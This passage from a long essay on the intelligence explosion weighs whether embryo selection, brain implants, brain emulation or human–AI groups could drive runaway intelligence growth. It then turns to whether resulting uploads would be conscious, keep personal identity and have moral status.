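The bottom row is not an explosion in Good's sense, although it looks like the fastest one, because embryos do no research. The same scientists would choose the embryos in every round without becoming more intelligent themselves. If the scientists stopped after ten rounds, the children would be 2.59 times as intelligent as the donors (1.1¹⁰), but would need about 25 years to grow up and learn genetics before they could improve the method. Five of these longer cycles would be enough, since 2.59⁵ is about 117.

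Chalmers allows decades for the rise from just above the human level to superintelligence. Both methods that rely on a new generation would take longer. More intelligent researchers could do little to speed them up, because even if they designed each enhancement in an afternoon, their children would still take 25 years to grow up. Adults who enhanced themselves could reach superintelligence within decades, but only if they could design, test and recover from a major change to the brain every year.

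All these times depend on percentage gains in intelligence, which IQ tests cannot measure because IQ is not a ratio scale. A score of 130 means that someone did better than about 98% of people, not that she is 30% more intelligent than someone who scored 100. So no number of points equals a gain of 10%, and nobody can say how many rounds of selection would produce a hundredfold rise. Very high scores also lose their meaning because there are too few people to compare. By definition, an IQ of 200 would occur about once in 80 billion people, roughly ten times as many as are alive. A child with a predicted score of 215 might be extraordinarily intelligent, but researchers would need a different test to measure that.

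### Hanson's objection

Hanson thinks that ordinary progress will make people superintelligent without any special feedback loop. The Flynn effect is part of his case, but culture and technology have raised what people can do much faster than test scores have risen. He also argues that curing diseases or ending poverty depends on the ability of a whole civilisation, not that of a person working without help. He thinks today's civilisation is already as far beyond the people of 100,000 years ago at many mental tasks as they were beyond a mouse.

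Chalmers answers that this ignores the time limit. He says the Flynn effect would add 90 IQ points in 300 years, too few for AI++. He grants that economic and cultural growth may be more powerful. But if the last increase as large as the one from mouse to human took 100,000 years, he sees no reason to expect another within centuries, and he says Hanson gives no argument for such an enormous speed-up.

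Chalmers is right about the test scores, but the second part of his reply is not quite fair, because Hanson does give a reason. He points out that growth has sped up enormously before. By his estimates, the human population doubled about every 100,000 years when people foraged and about every thousand years when they farmed, and the industrial economy doubles about every fifteen years. Another change of this size would cut the doubling time to a few months. But two earlier changes are a weak basis for predicting a third, and an economy can grow without people becoming more intelligent.

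The rise in test scores is also a poor model for an intelligence explosion. If each generation's gain had enabled a proportional gain in the next, the rise should have accelerated. Instead, it was fairly steady for much of the twentieth century, and *SRG 4* notes that it may be ending. In Norway, the scores of young men called up for military service peaked among those born in the mid-1970s and then fell. Better schools and nutrition probably explain much of the rise, and further improvements in both help less once nearly everyone has them.

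### Limits of a biological core

Chalmers gives two reasons to expect biological brains to fall behind. Neurons are slow, and the brain's architecture may limit what it can do even with plenty of time. Most people, for example, can keep only about four things in mind at once. An enhancement might double that number, but a computer's designer can choose the size of its memory from the start.

Doubling the brain's volume without changing its shape would make it 26% longer, so signals would take 26% longer to cross it. If its tissue used energy at the same rate, it would need 40 watts instead of 20, with only 59% more surface through which to lose the heat. By these figures, a brain could grow considerably, but not a hundredfold.

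Brains are also harder to copy and edit than software. According to Pearce's *Humans and Intelligent Machines* (2020), believers in a software explosion rely on software being easy to copy and edit. Brains could still become far more intelligent, but each improvement would take longer and be harder to undo than it would in software.

### Which conditions could enhanced humans meet?

An intelligence explosion requires people to be able to create someone more intelligent than anyone alive today. Biology probably permits this, since there is little reason to think that the most intelligent people have the best possible genes. In the simplified genome above, someone five standard deviations above the average would still have only 5,250 of the 10,000 better versions. One round of embryo selection would not usually be enough, because a child who gains 6 or even 11.5 points is normally still well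 within the present human range. Many rounds, or several hundred successful edits, might be enough.

The gains are much less likely to stay proportional. Enhanced scientists would depend on biomedical research, and Thorstad's figures for drug development are among the clearest examples of falling returns. They would also find the variants with the largest effects first. After using all the helpful variants that already exist, they would have to invent new ones, for which no population could provide data. More intelligent researchers might overcome these difficulties, but nobody has tested how much enhancing geneticists would improve the next enhancement.

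Every method that works through children is also likely to be too slow. Enhancing adults could in principle be fast enough, but no drug or gene edit has yet produced a large, lasting gain in a healthy adult's intelligence. Biological enhancement could in principle produce the better successor that an intelligence explosion requires, but proportional gains remain unproven and a rapid rise looks unlikely.

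Enhanced people could still contribute to an explosion by working on something other than their own biology. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought repeated embryo selection might be one of very few technologies that could raise human intelligence enough to affect how AI develops, but it could not tell whether the effect would be good or bad. A generation of exceptional scientists might make AI safer or just build it sooner. Chalmers expects that people will eventually either replace the biological core or design wholly new systems. An enhanced scientist who wanted a more intelligent successor within a few years would have a strong reason to do the same, because neither option requires waiting for a child to grow up.

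## Could implants, brain emulations or groups lead to an intelligence explosion?

A scientist who wanted a more intelligent successor without waiting for a child to grow up could connect her brain to a machine, copy her brain into a computer, or form a group of people and AI systems that is more capable than any of its members. Some parts of each of these systems can improve quickly, but others cannot, and the slow parts can hold back everything that depends on them.

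### The extended mind

Vinge remarked that a person with a PhD and a good computer workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. According to Clark and Chalmers's 1998 extended mind thesis, the person and the workstation may be a single cognitive system, though most people would say that the person was taking the test and using the workstation as an aid.

Their main example is Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes down whatever he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address and goes. Inga, whose memory is normal, simply recalls the address. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook plays the same role for Otto as memory does for Inga, and that he therefore believed the museum was at that address even before he looked it up. If a process would count as thinking inside the head, they see no reason to exclude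 it because it happens outside. They do not extend this to every object a person uses, such as a library book Otto has never opened. The notebook qualifies because he always carries it, can consult it easily and automatically trusts what he finds there.

Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that a tool can affect thinking without being part of it. This dispute matters less for a singularity than it may seem, because on either view researchers could measure the capacity G of a woman and her computer together. The sequence continues if the pair can create a more capable pair, which can create an even more capable one. Clark and Chalmers could say that the woman had become more intelligent, while their critics could say that she had acquired better tools.

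Chalmers lists an increasingly sophisticated environment among the possible ways to enhance a brain. Tools are easier to upgrade than neurons. But a biologist who merely switches to a better AI model every year is like the woman who bought a new implant every year. The company that makes the model produces the gains, so they do not amount to an intelligence explosion.

### When the person becomes the bottleneck

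A 2011 essay in Discover predicts a "cybernetic singularity", in which people and computers gradually merge. Computers would calculate and retrieve information while people supplied imagination and abstract thought, and together they would outperform either alone. The essay's evidence is Garry Kasparov's "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of a computer. It predicts no sudden take-off, because interfaces will improve gradually and every augmented mind will still have a person at its centre.

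The evidence is now out of date. Chess programs are so strong that a person who overrules one usually makes the move worse, and language models do much of the creative work that the essay assigned to people. The prediction about take-off has held up better, because a person at the centre of the process would slow down every round of improvement.

Suppose a woman and her computer need 100 days to design their next upgrade. The computer works for 50 days, and she spends another 50 deciding what to try and judging the results. Each upgrade doubles the computer's speed but not hers. Successive rounds take 100, 75, 62.5 and 56.25 days, and no round takes less than 50. If the computer could do the whole job without her, the rounds would take 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 days, and infinitely many of them would fit into 100 days, as in the speed explosion.

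The pair could save time by leaving more decisions to the computer. If they did this in every round, however, she would soon contribute almost nothing. She might still choose the goals, but the intelligence explosion that started with her would have become an explosion of AI.

### What brain implants can do

A brain–computer interface records the activity of neurons and translates it into commands for a machine. Engineers often measure its performance in bits per second, which combines the speed and accuracy of the user's choices. Correctly picking one of 1,024 equally likely targets conveys 10 bits.

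In 2017 three patients in a Stanford trial achieved 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant*. CHIP.pl's *50 tysięcy godzin pracy ludzkiego mózgu nauczyło Neuralink nowej sztuczki* (2026) ("50,000 hours of human brain activity taught Neuralink a new trick") reports that the record at Neuralink, Elon Musk's implant company, reached 11.32 bits per second in 2026. Neuralink says most able-bodied people score lower. Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026) gives the company's average for an able-bodied person with a mouse as 8 to 10 bits per second. But CHIP.pl warns that laboratories use different tasks and methods, and that the record comes from the company's own publication.

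Implants also let people type and speak:

- Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* describes a test with two people. The faster one typed 22 words a minute by trying to move paralysed fingers, and got 1.6% of the words wrong.
- Some Neuralink participants have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining movements of ten fingers.
- One participant in Neuralink's speech trial produced 75 words a minute with an error rate of 5.8%, according to the Russian report *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026).

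Few people have such implants. Neuralink had 21 participants worldwide in January 2026, and no regulator had approved any of its devices by the end of October. UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* reports that seven people had their surgery in London between October and December 2025. In March 2026 China's regulator became the first to approve an implant of this invasive kind for clinical use, according to Chu's *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* (2026). The device controls an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal injuries to grip. By November doctors had written 12 prescriptions for it, and about 120 people in China had lived with an implant from one of several teams for more than a month, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026) ("Number of brain–computer implant patients in China reaches 120").

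These devices restore abilities that illness or injury took away, but they do not make anyone better at reasoning. Work with healthy volunteers has the same limit. Meta trained a system on about 22,000 sentences that nine people typed while a scanner measured the magnetic activity of their brains. The system decodes what a person is typing, so it does not give them an ability they lacked.

Neuralink's cursor record comes closest to enhancement, since it may exceed normal performance. But any gain is small, and a healthy person would communicate more slowly through the cursor than by speaking, which carries about 40 bits a second.

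Links may become much faster. In 1993 Vinge thought that even 100 bits per second would be of great use to stroke patients. That is about nine times the present cursor record. In *Think Fast*, Paradromics claims that its device exceeds 200 bits per second on a benchmark the company introduced itself, though this should not be taken as the speed at which a patient can communicate. Vinge estimated that a connection to the optic nerve might carry a million bits per second, but only with extremely precise electrodes.

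Adding a new pathway to the brain would be harder still, and he suggested adding the connections while an embryo's brain was developing, starting with animals. If people needed such implants, each generation would again have to wait for its children to grow up.

Even with a faster link, the main bottleneck would be how quickly a user can understand the AI's output. In Neuralink's test with Grok, an AI model from another of Musk's companies, a man who could no longer move or speak stated a task in his thoughts and Grok operated the computer for him. A few words can start hours of work, so the speed of the instructions hardly matters. But if an AI agent writes 75 words a second and its user reads 250 words a minute, she needs 18 hours to read what it writes in one hour. To keep up, she would need an implant that made her understand faster, which none of these devices is designed to do.

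So far the machine side has improved much faster than the brain. Neuralink's new software, trained on more than 50,000 hours of recordings, reads the same kind of brain more reliably, and some users now spend ten minutes a week recalibrating their implants instead of ten minutes a day.

### How to emulate a brain

Brain emulation would remove the biological part entirely while keeping the way it works. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) defines an emulation as a model that produces the same outputs as a brain by the same internal causes, at some chosen level of detail. It uses "simulation" for a model that needs to match only the outputs. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might imitate her style. If asked about a childhood memory she never wrote down, it would probably make something up, while an emulation would have the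 memory or report that it was missing.

The work has three stages.

1. *Recording.* Researchers measure the activity of neurons in a living brain, and ideally switch some on or off to see how others respond.
2. *Mapping.* After death, they preserve the brain chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph these with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct the mistakes. The finished wiring diagram is a connectome.
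3. *Modelling.* Programmers represent each neuron by equations and connect the neurons according to the map. They adjust the unknown values until the model's activity matches the recordings, and can then give it a real or simulated body.

Progress depends heavily on the size of the brain, as the findings of Zanichelli and colleagues show.

| Animal | Wiring map | Largest recordings | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
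| Roundworm | About ten complete maps | About half of the neurons at once | Reproduce basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | Complete maps of adult brains | Tens of thousands of neurons | Cover the whole brain and predict circuits for feeding and grooming |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain | Reproduce some eye and swimming responses |
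| Mouse | One cubic millimetre, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, 1% of the brain | Cover detailed circuits in the cortex |
| Human | One cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the brain | Very small regions, in patients | Test human-scale computing with simplified neurons |

The fruit fly best shows what a connectome makes possible. Its brain has about 139,000 neurons. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues built a model from the wiring and the chemical signals that each neuron probably uses. Every model neuron follows the same simple rule: it adds up its inputs, gradually loses the charge they add, and fires if the total passes a threshold. When the researchers activated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, it correctly predicted which other neurons respond to taste and help to start feeding.

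Predicting a few circuits is impressive for a model with such simple neurons, but it is much less than reproducing a fly. Most models leave out neuromodulators, the chemicals that change how whole groups of neurons behave. A map of the connections also does not show exactly how strongly one neuron affects another, and recordings that could show this rarely come from the same animal as the map. No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal at once.

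The human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's. Mapping cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first roundworm and about $100 in recent zebrafish projects. At $100 each, mapping 86 billion neurons would still cost $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill at least two trillion gigabytes. In the human sample, researchers had fully checked only 104 of about 16,000 neurons. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on brain emulation.

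This is consistent with Chalmers's estimate that simulating the brain's cells and connections could take until the end of the century. Emulation is an unlikely source of the first human-level AI, since other kinds of AI are much further advanced. AI that traces neurons is already one reason costs have fallen, so more capable AI may well lead to emulation rather than result from it.

### From an accurate copy to a better mind

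Suppose engineers emulate a mathematician. The first version makes elementary mistakes that she would never make, the second makes fewer, and the tenth is as good at mathematics as she is. An eleventh version that copied her neurons more exactly would resemble her more closely but would be no better at mathematics. This is why Chalmers says that some other method must supplement emulation.

The simplest change would be to run the emulation faster. At a thousand times the speed of her brain, it would do a year's thinking in less than nine hours. But speed alone would not make it more intelligent, and it still could not solve a problem that she could never solve in any amount of time. Emulating a mammal's brain even at normal speed also strains today's computers. The main difficulties are memory and moving data between chips, more than calculation.

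*Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) argues that a technological explosion would inevitably involve a speed explosion but not necessarily an intelligence explosion. People who all ran at the same higher speed would experience progress at a normal pace. Ordinary humans outside would soon be unable to perceive the change as an intelligence explosion, which raises the question of whether one had happened. Testers could in principle answer this using Chalmers's behavioural measure, by setting problems with no time limit and checking whether later emulations solved any that earlier ones could not.

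Copying emulations would save time on education. At a thousand times normal speed, one emulation could study neuroscience for ten subjective years in less than four days, and its operators could then make ten thousand copies of it. An enhanced child would need about 25 years to reach the same level. But the copies would begin with the same knowledge and blind spots, so they would probably make fewer discoveries than ten thousand different experts.

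To make the emulation more intelligent, engineers would have to edit it. They could add neurons without fitting them into a skull, and choose the signal delay between distant regions. They could make a thousand variants, put each through a simulated month of tests in about 43 minutes, and keep the best. An unchanged backup would protect the original, but discarding the failures might be seriously wrong if emulations are conscious. If some edits worked, emulation and editing together would be an extendible method.

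Progress would then be limited by knowledge of which edits help. Most changes to a working brain would probably do nothing or cause harm, and researchers do not yet know which biological details even a faithful copy needs. Rapid trial and error might find the first improvements. For an explosion, the improved emulations would also have to be better at finding further improvements, by enough to offset the greater difficulty of those that remain. Emulation makes experiments faster, and safer for the original person, but it provides no evidence that emulations would improve in this way.

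### Groups as intelligent systems

Vinge suggested treating a team linked by computers as a "combination organism" and inventing rules to keep it focused and stop egos from getting in the way of expertise. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that intelligence has always been social, and that the traditional picture of one giant mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong.

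Evans and colleagues argue largely from history. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on earlier knowledge without rediscovering it, and writing, law and bureaucracy let institutions plan over longer periods than any member could. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the economy, and Evans and colleagues regard the accounting system as functionally more intelligent than he was.

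They expect the next intelligence explosion to come from eight billion people interacting with hundreds of billions or more AI agents. Mixed teams of people and AI, which they call "centaurs", are already common. An agent with a hard problem can also copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Any copy that gets stuck can do the same.

Evans and colleagues also cite their experiments on two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. The models' written reasoning resembled a debate between different perspectives that questioned and corrected one another. Strengthening this pattern made the models more accurate on hard tasks, and training that rewarded only accuracy made the pattern more common. These results suggest that the organisation of reasoning matters as well as its length. They are weaker evidence about groups, because a single model produced all the perspectives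 and could equally be described as one system checking its work carefully.

Real groups may have something like general intelligence. In 2010, Anita Woolley and her colleagues found that groups that did well at one kind of task tended to do well at others, as individuals do. They also found that members' average intelligence explained little of the differences between groups, but some later research found that members' intelligence explained most of them. Either way, researchers can compare groups by what they achieve, which is all the capacity G requires.

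It is less clear what a superintelligent group would have to surpass. No single person could design every part of an airliner, so a large manufacturer already exceeds the most intelligent human at some tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Leibo, Dafoe and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard, describing superintelligence as a system more capable than large organisations of humans. It lists collectives of many AI agents among four possible routes to superintelligence. This standard is better for groups, because if a group only had to surpass an individual human, a singularity might have begun with the first large company.

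### Can a group make itself more intelligent?

A firm can improve almost every part of itself. It can hire better people, buy faster computers and change who reports to whom, and a more capable firm may be better at all of these. *Open Ended Intelligence* (2015) argues more generally that whenever a population of cognitive units is varied enough, a new unit can emerge at a higher level, with no limit in principle to the number of levels. The argument is philosophical and includes no estimate of how quickly new levels should appear.

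An AI company is the clearest existing example of the loop. Its employees and models together build new models, which then help build the next ones. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic came from such a group, in which the models improve fastest and human reviewers can delay the rest of the work.

Adding members to a group can make it more likely to find an improvement. Suppose each researcher has a 1% chance of finding the next improvement within a year. If a hundred work independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 63%, and with a thousand it is almost 100%. But if the improvement is beyond all of them, a million will do no better than one. Copies that make the same mistakes also add little, because their attempts are not independent.

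A group can sometimes solve a problem that no member could solve alone if it divides the problem into parts, as airliner designers do. Its success depends on how well the parts fit together, and coordination gets harder as the group grows. If everyone had to consult everyone else, ten members would need 45 links and a thousand would need 499,500. A hierarchy needs far fewer, but the people at the top can absorb only a fraction of what the others know. AI agents could exchange information faster than people, but they would still need a way to decide whose results to trust.

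The historical examples do not show whether groups can amplify themselves. Nobody designed language to create a more intelligent society, and the changes that Evans and colleagues describe took thousands of years. Much of this cultural change seems as indirect as natural selection, which Chalmers does not count as creation. Firms have been able to reorganise themselves deliberately for centuries, yet none has started a runaway growth of intelligence. This is fairly good evidence against an explosion in groups made up only of people, but weaker evidence against one in groups whose members include software that the group can copy and rewrite.

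One can attribute any intelligence explosion to a group by defining the group broadly enough. Even an AI system that redesigned itself without help would belong to a society that supplied its electricity. A useful test of whether a group's organisation contributes to the growth is to keep the members the same and change only how they work together. The organisation is contributing if the new arrangement produces better results, especially better ideas for the next arrangement. If results improve only when the group gets a better model, most of the growth comes from the model.

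Groups have one advantage over a person with an implant because they can replace their slowest members without stopping. A firm could hand over reviewing to AI systems, then planning, and eventually management, while keeping its name, property and contracts. If an intelligence explosion followed, the same firm might go through all of it, even if its founders had no part in most of it.

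## Would the resulting beings be conscious, be the same people and have moral status?

Chalmers measures intelligence by behaviour, and none of his premises requires a system to be conscious, to be the same person as an earlier one, or to have moral status, which means having interests that count for their own sake. Suppose engineers destroy a mathematician's brain to scan it, and the emulation made from the scan designs a more intelligent successor. The mathematician may have died during the scan, and the emulation may feel nothing, but the intelligence explosion could still go ahead. Consciousness, identity and moral status still affect whether an explosion would be good for anyone and whether people would want to take part in it.

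The answers to these questions could depend on what a system is made of, even if an intelligence explosion does not. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025) takes intelligence to be about what a system does, so a good enough simulation of intelligence may itself be intelligent. For example, a computer that simulates a chess player does play chess. Consciousness means that there is "something it is like" to be the system, in the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase, and a simulation may not reproduce that, just as a computer can simulate a rainstorm without anything inside it getting wet. Much of the dispute over conscious machines is about whether simulating consciousness would be enough to produce it.

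### The Chinese room and the Chinese nation

Searle and Block argued that a system could act like a person without having a mind. In a thought experiment from 1980, Searle sits in a locked room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. He looks up the shapes, copies out the characters that the rules specify and passes them back. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. A computer running a program with the same rules would do only what he does, so Searle concludes that running a program is not enough for understanding.

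The best-known reply is that the whole room understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, as a neuron is only one part of a brain. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him and he would still not understand Chinese.

Other critics suggested a program that simulates every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain, which is much closer to emulation. Searle responded by imagining a man who turns valves in a huge network of water pipes, with one valve for each connection between neurons. He thought it absurd that the man and the pipes together would understand Chinese. In his view, they would copy the pattern of firing in a brain but leave out the causal powers that produce thought. He regarded the brain as a machine that thinks, and accepted that an artificial machine could have the same powers and would then think too.

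In 1978 Block imagined the people of China acting as a brain. Each person would act as one neuron, receiving radio signals and sending others according to simple rules, and together they would control an artificial body. Block doubted that the nation as a whole would have any experiences. In 1981 he described a machine that would converse sensibly just by looking up stored replies, with one for every course that a conversation of limited length could take.

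Block's conversation machine shows that the right outputs do not prove that a system has a mind. Chalmers can accept this, because he claims only that a system will have the important inner aspects of a mind if it duplicates people's internal computational structure as well as their outputs. The conversation machine has nothing like that structure. The pipes and the nation do have it, so they are harder cases for him, but they mainly show that such a mind is hard to imagine. A visitor small enough to walk among the neurons of a living brain would see cells exchanging chemicals and would find it just as hard to believe that the brain was in pain.

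### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

In *Mind Uploading* (2014), an excerpt from his 2010 article, Chalmers admits that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious. He says the same is true of neurons, so he sees no reason to assume from the start that only neurons can be conscious. His main argument is a thought experiment about gradual replacement.

Chalmers imagines a tiny device that attaches itself to one neuron in a woman's brain, learns to respond to every input exactly as the neuron does, and then replaces it. More devices replace more neurons until none are left. Because each device affects its neighbours as the neuron did, the woman behaves as she would have without the operation, and she still says that she is conscious. Chalmers considers three things that could happen to her consciousness during the replacement.

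1. *It disappears suddenly.* One replacement turns full consciousness into none. If the component was a large one, the engineers could have replaced it in ten smaller parts, and each of those in ten smaller parts again. In the end, either consciousness fades over several parts or a single neuron, or something even smaller, makes all the difference. Chalmers considers the latter extremely unlikely.
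2. *It fades.* Halfway through, the woman might see in black and white, or have no experience of sound. But she would still praise the colours of a sunset and believe that nothing had changed. She would be thinking normally while being badly wrong about her own experience, which Chalmers also finds implausible.
3. *It stays.* She remains fully conscious throughout, and so is the silicon system at the end.

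That leaves the third possibility, which implies that the silicon system is conscious, but perhaps not in the same way as before. Chalmers addresses this with an argument he calls "dancing qualia". Suppose the silicon version of the woman's visual system made her experience blue where her neurons make her experience red. Engineers could install both and connect them to a switch. Each time someone flipped the switch, her experience would change between red and blue, but she would behave identically and notice nothing. Since this is hard to believe, Chalmers concludes that the two systems produce the same experiences.

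He therefore calls consciousness an organisational invariant, meaning that any two systems with the same causal organisation have the same conscious states, whatever they are made of. Being a computer is also an organisational invariant, since a simulated computer really does compute, but wetness is not, so a simulated storm is dry.

The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything a neuron does in response to its inputs. Chalmers acknowledges that if some part of the brain works in a non-computable way, no program can have the same organisation as the brain. So if the brain works as Penrose describes, the argument does not apply to digital copies of it. The argument might still apply to artificial parts that used the same non-computable process as the neurons they replaced.

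Even for computable brains, the conclusion covers only systems organised like a brain that is already conscious. An intelligence explosion is supposed to produce better designs, and after dozens of generations these may not be organised like any brain. Organisational invariance gives no reason to affirm or deny that such a superintelligence would be conscious.

### Biological views of consciousness

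Seth reports that Block thinks the replacement argument begs the question. If consciousness depends on living tissue, it will change as the tissue disappears, and the woman may not notice, because a person's experience can change without her experiencing the change. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel (2026), in *AI and Consciousness*, adds that the woman's reports are poor evidence, because the procedure guarantees that she will make the same reports whether or not she is still conscious. This is a good objection to anyone who takes her word for it, but Chalmers relies more on how strange it would be for a mind to work perfectly and be completely mistaken about its own experience. A biological theorist has to accept that this could happen.

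Seth and Schwitzgebel also doubt that anyone could make the replacement parts, and both draw on work by the philosopher Rosa Cao. Nitric oxide, one of the brain's chemical signals, passes through cell membranes, so a silicon neuron would have to detect it in an unmanageable number of places. Some neurons seem to fire partly to protect themselves from harmful oxygen compounds, a danger silicon does not face. Schwitzgebel suspects that only another living neuron could do everything a neuron does.

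If Seth is right, nobody could replace a brain's neurons gradually, but someone might still be able to emulate a whole brain, because a computer could simulate the nitric oxide and the membranes along with the neurons. When Greenfield stressed how much neurons change, Chalmers similarly replied that simulating their chemistry would take more detail but that he saw no obstacle in principle. The replacement argument, however, depends on a series of small steps from the living brain to the emulation, and those steps would not be possible. Philosophers can still imagine them, but Seth replies that people learn little about the real world by imagining things they have good reason to think are physically impossible.

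Seth's own view is biological naturalism, the claim that only living systems can be conscious, though perhaps not all of them are. He starts from the theory that the brain constantly predicts the signals from its senses and corrects its errors. Many of these predictions concern the inside of the body and serve mainly to keep things like blood pressure within safe limits. Seth connects this regulation with emotion and mood, which feel good or bad in a way that seeing a chair does not. Even single cells work to stay alive, and unlike computers, they continually rebuild themselves. Seth argues that what a living system does is inseparable from what it is, whereas software is separable from the machine that runs it.

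This may explain why human experience contains so much hunger, pain and mood. It is weaker evidence that only living things can be conscious, and Seth does not claim to have ruled out conscious machines. He thinks they become more plausible as AI becomes more like a brain or a living thing, and he does not insist that life must be based on carbon.

Critics have mostly attacked the inference that because consciousness is connected with life, it is impossible without it. Schwitzgebel complains that nobody has properly explained why a system that does not maintain itself could not be conscious. He adds that an AI could maintain itself, and describes a solar-powered robot that seeks out energy, detects cracks in its shell, orders or builds spare parts and makes copies of itself. Johannes Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, doubts that most of the properties Seth discusses are unique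 to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another commentary on Seth's article, points to hybrids of evolved and engineered materials, and argues that it is very unlikely that anyone can place convincing limits on what a conscious system could be made of.

Schwitzgebel also argues that some biology different from ours can probably support consciousness. The observable universe contains about a trillion galaxies, so intelligent life has probably evolved elsewhere, and it is unlikely to share the fine details of human neurons. It would be a suspicious coincidence if only the inhabitants of Earth were conscious. Schwitzgebel admits that silicon chips might still be unable to support consciousness, since all conscious aliens might share some feature that chips lack.

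Schwitzgebel's essay *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* distinguishes two versions of biological naturalism. In the first, a system made of the wrong material would also lack some important psychological ability, so its lack of consciousness might show in what it can do. In the second, two systems could be alike in every important psychological respect even though only one is conscious. The second version fits better with an unconscious intelligence explosion, but its defenders have to claim that whatever important role consciousness plays in thinking, an unconscious system could fill it equally well. Schwitzgebel considers this a serious drawback.

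Block accepts something close to the second version. He thinks that consciousness may depend on the biological mechanism behind a mental role as well as on the role itself. The same role can have different mechanisms. For example, a glass and a biscuit are both fragile because they break when dropped, but they break through different mechanisms. Block discussed "Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?" on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape in January 2026.

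The dispute affects some candidates for a singularity much more than others. Gene-edited people would have living brains, so Seth's view gives no reason to doubt that they would be conscious. Neurons in a dish are at least made of the right kind of material, even if there are far too few of them. Digital emulations and language models are the doubtful cases, and a person who replaced more and more of her brain with implants would gradually become a doubtful case too. Bradford Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* identifies the claim that experiences require biological states as especially crucial to whether AI could be conscious. There is currently no good test of this claim. Every being that people generally agree is conscious is alive, but this doesn't show that consciousness requires life, since until recently every being that could hold a conversation was also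 alive.

### Would the upload be the same person?

Even if an upload were conscious, it might not be the same person as the original. Chalmers imagines a molecule-for-molecule twin of himself. The twin would have the same organisation and therefore, on Chalmers's account, the same experiences. But if someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, so having the same organisation is not enough to make the twin the same person.

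Biological theorists of identity think a person survives only if her brain or her living body does. Psychological theorists think she survives if her later mental states are connected to her earlier ones in the right way, for example by memory. Closest-continuer theorists think she survives as whichever later being is most closely related to her. The three groups disagree about three kinds of uploading: gradual, as in the replacement argument; destructive, in which the scan destroys the brain at once; and nondestructive, which leaves the original person alive.

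| View | Gradual | Destructive | Nondestructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | Probably dies, though it is unclear when | Dies | Survives as the original, not as the upload |
| Psychological | Survives, if the upload is conscious | Survives, if the upload is conscious | Both have a claim to be her |
| Closest continuer | Survives | Survives | Survives as the original, not as the upload |

Philosophers are divided on personal identity. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 34% favoured a psychological view and 17% a biological one. The survey did not ask about uploading, but it did ask about a teletransporter that destroys a person and builds an exact copy from new matter. Overall, 38% leaned towards calling this survival and 31% towards calling it death. Those who held a psychological view favoured survival by 67% to 22%, while those who held a biological view favoured death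 by 70% to 12%.

Chalmers gives one argument on each side of whether an upload would be the same person as the original. The pessimistic one starts with nondestructive uploading. Suppose a computer runs DigiDave, an upload of a man named Dave, while Dave is still alive. Most people would say that the living man is Dave and DigiDave is a copy. If DigiDave is not Dave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying Dave's brain could turn DigiDave into him.

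A closest-continuer theorist answers that the destruction removes DigiDave's only rival. But many people find it unacceptable that Dave's survival would then depend on what happens to a different body. Chalmers prefers to treat the case as fission, like a brain whose two halves live on in separate bodies. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that neither resulting person would be identical to the original, who would nevertheless have what matters in survival twice over. Dave could likewise survive as both the living man and DigiDave without being identical to either.

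The optimistic argument uses gradual uploading. Suppose surgeons replace 1% of Dave's brain each month for a hundred months. Replacing 1% does not seem to turn him into someone else. If he is the same person after each operation, he is the same person after all of them. One can object that small changes add up, as they do when a man loses his hair one strand at a time. Survival might then be a matter of degree, and Dave would slowly die. Chalmers replies that the body already replaces much of the brain's matter over the years, so this might imply that everyone is slowly dying.

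Chalmers then speeds up the process. If the surgeons took ten hours, they would replace about 2.4 million neurons a second. Only about 0.0003% of Dave's brain would change in any tenth of a second, and he could stay conscious throughout. If they took ten seconds, 1% would change in each tenth of a second. Chalmers allows that continuity of consciousness is less certain at such speeds, but he finds it hard to say why survival should end at any particular speed. In the limiting case, the whole brain changes at once, which is destructive uploading.

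Chalmers thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the limit is different because nothing connects the old brain with the new system. Similarly, people commonly think that a ship stays the same ship if its planks are replaced one by one, but that a ship built from scratch to the same plan is a new one. Chalmers leans towards optimism but would hesitate before destructive uploading. He is fairly confident that people would survive gradual uploading, and would choose it himself over life in an increasingly slow biological body.

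### Corabi and Schneider's objections

The philosophers Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider doubt that anyone could survive uploading of either kind. According to Chalmers's summary, they object that a person who survived destructive uploading could be in Australia at one moment and in the United States the next without passing through the places between. They argue that objects do not move like this.

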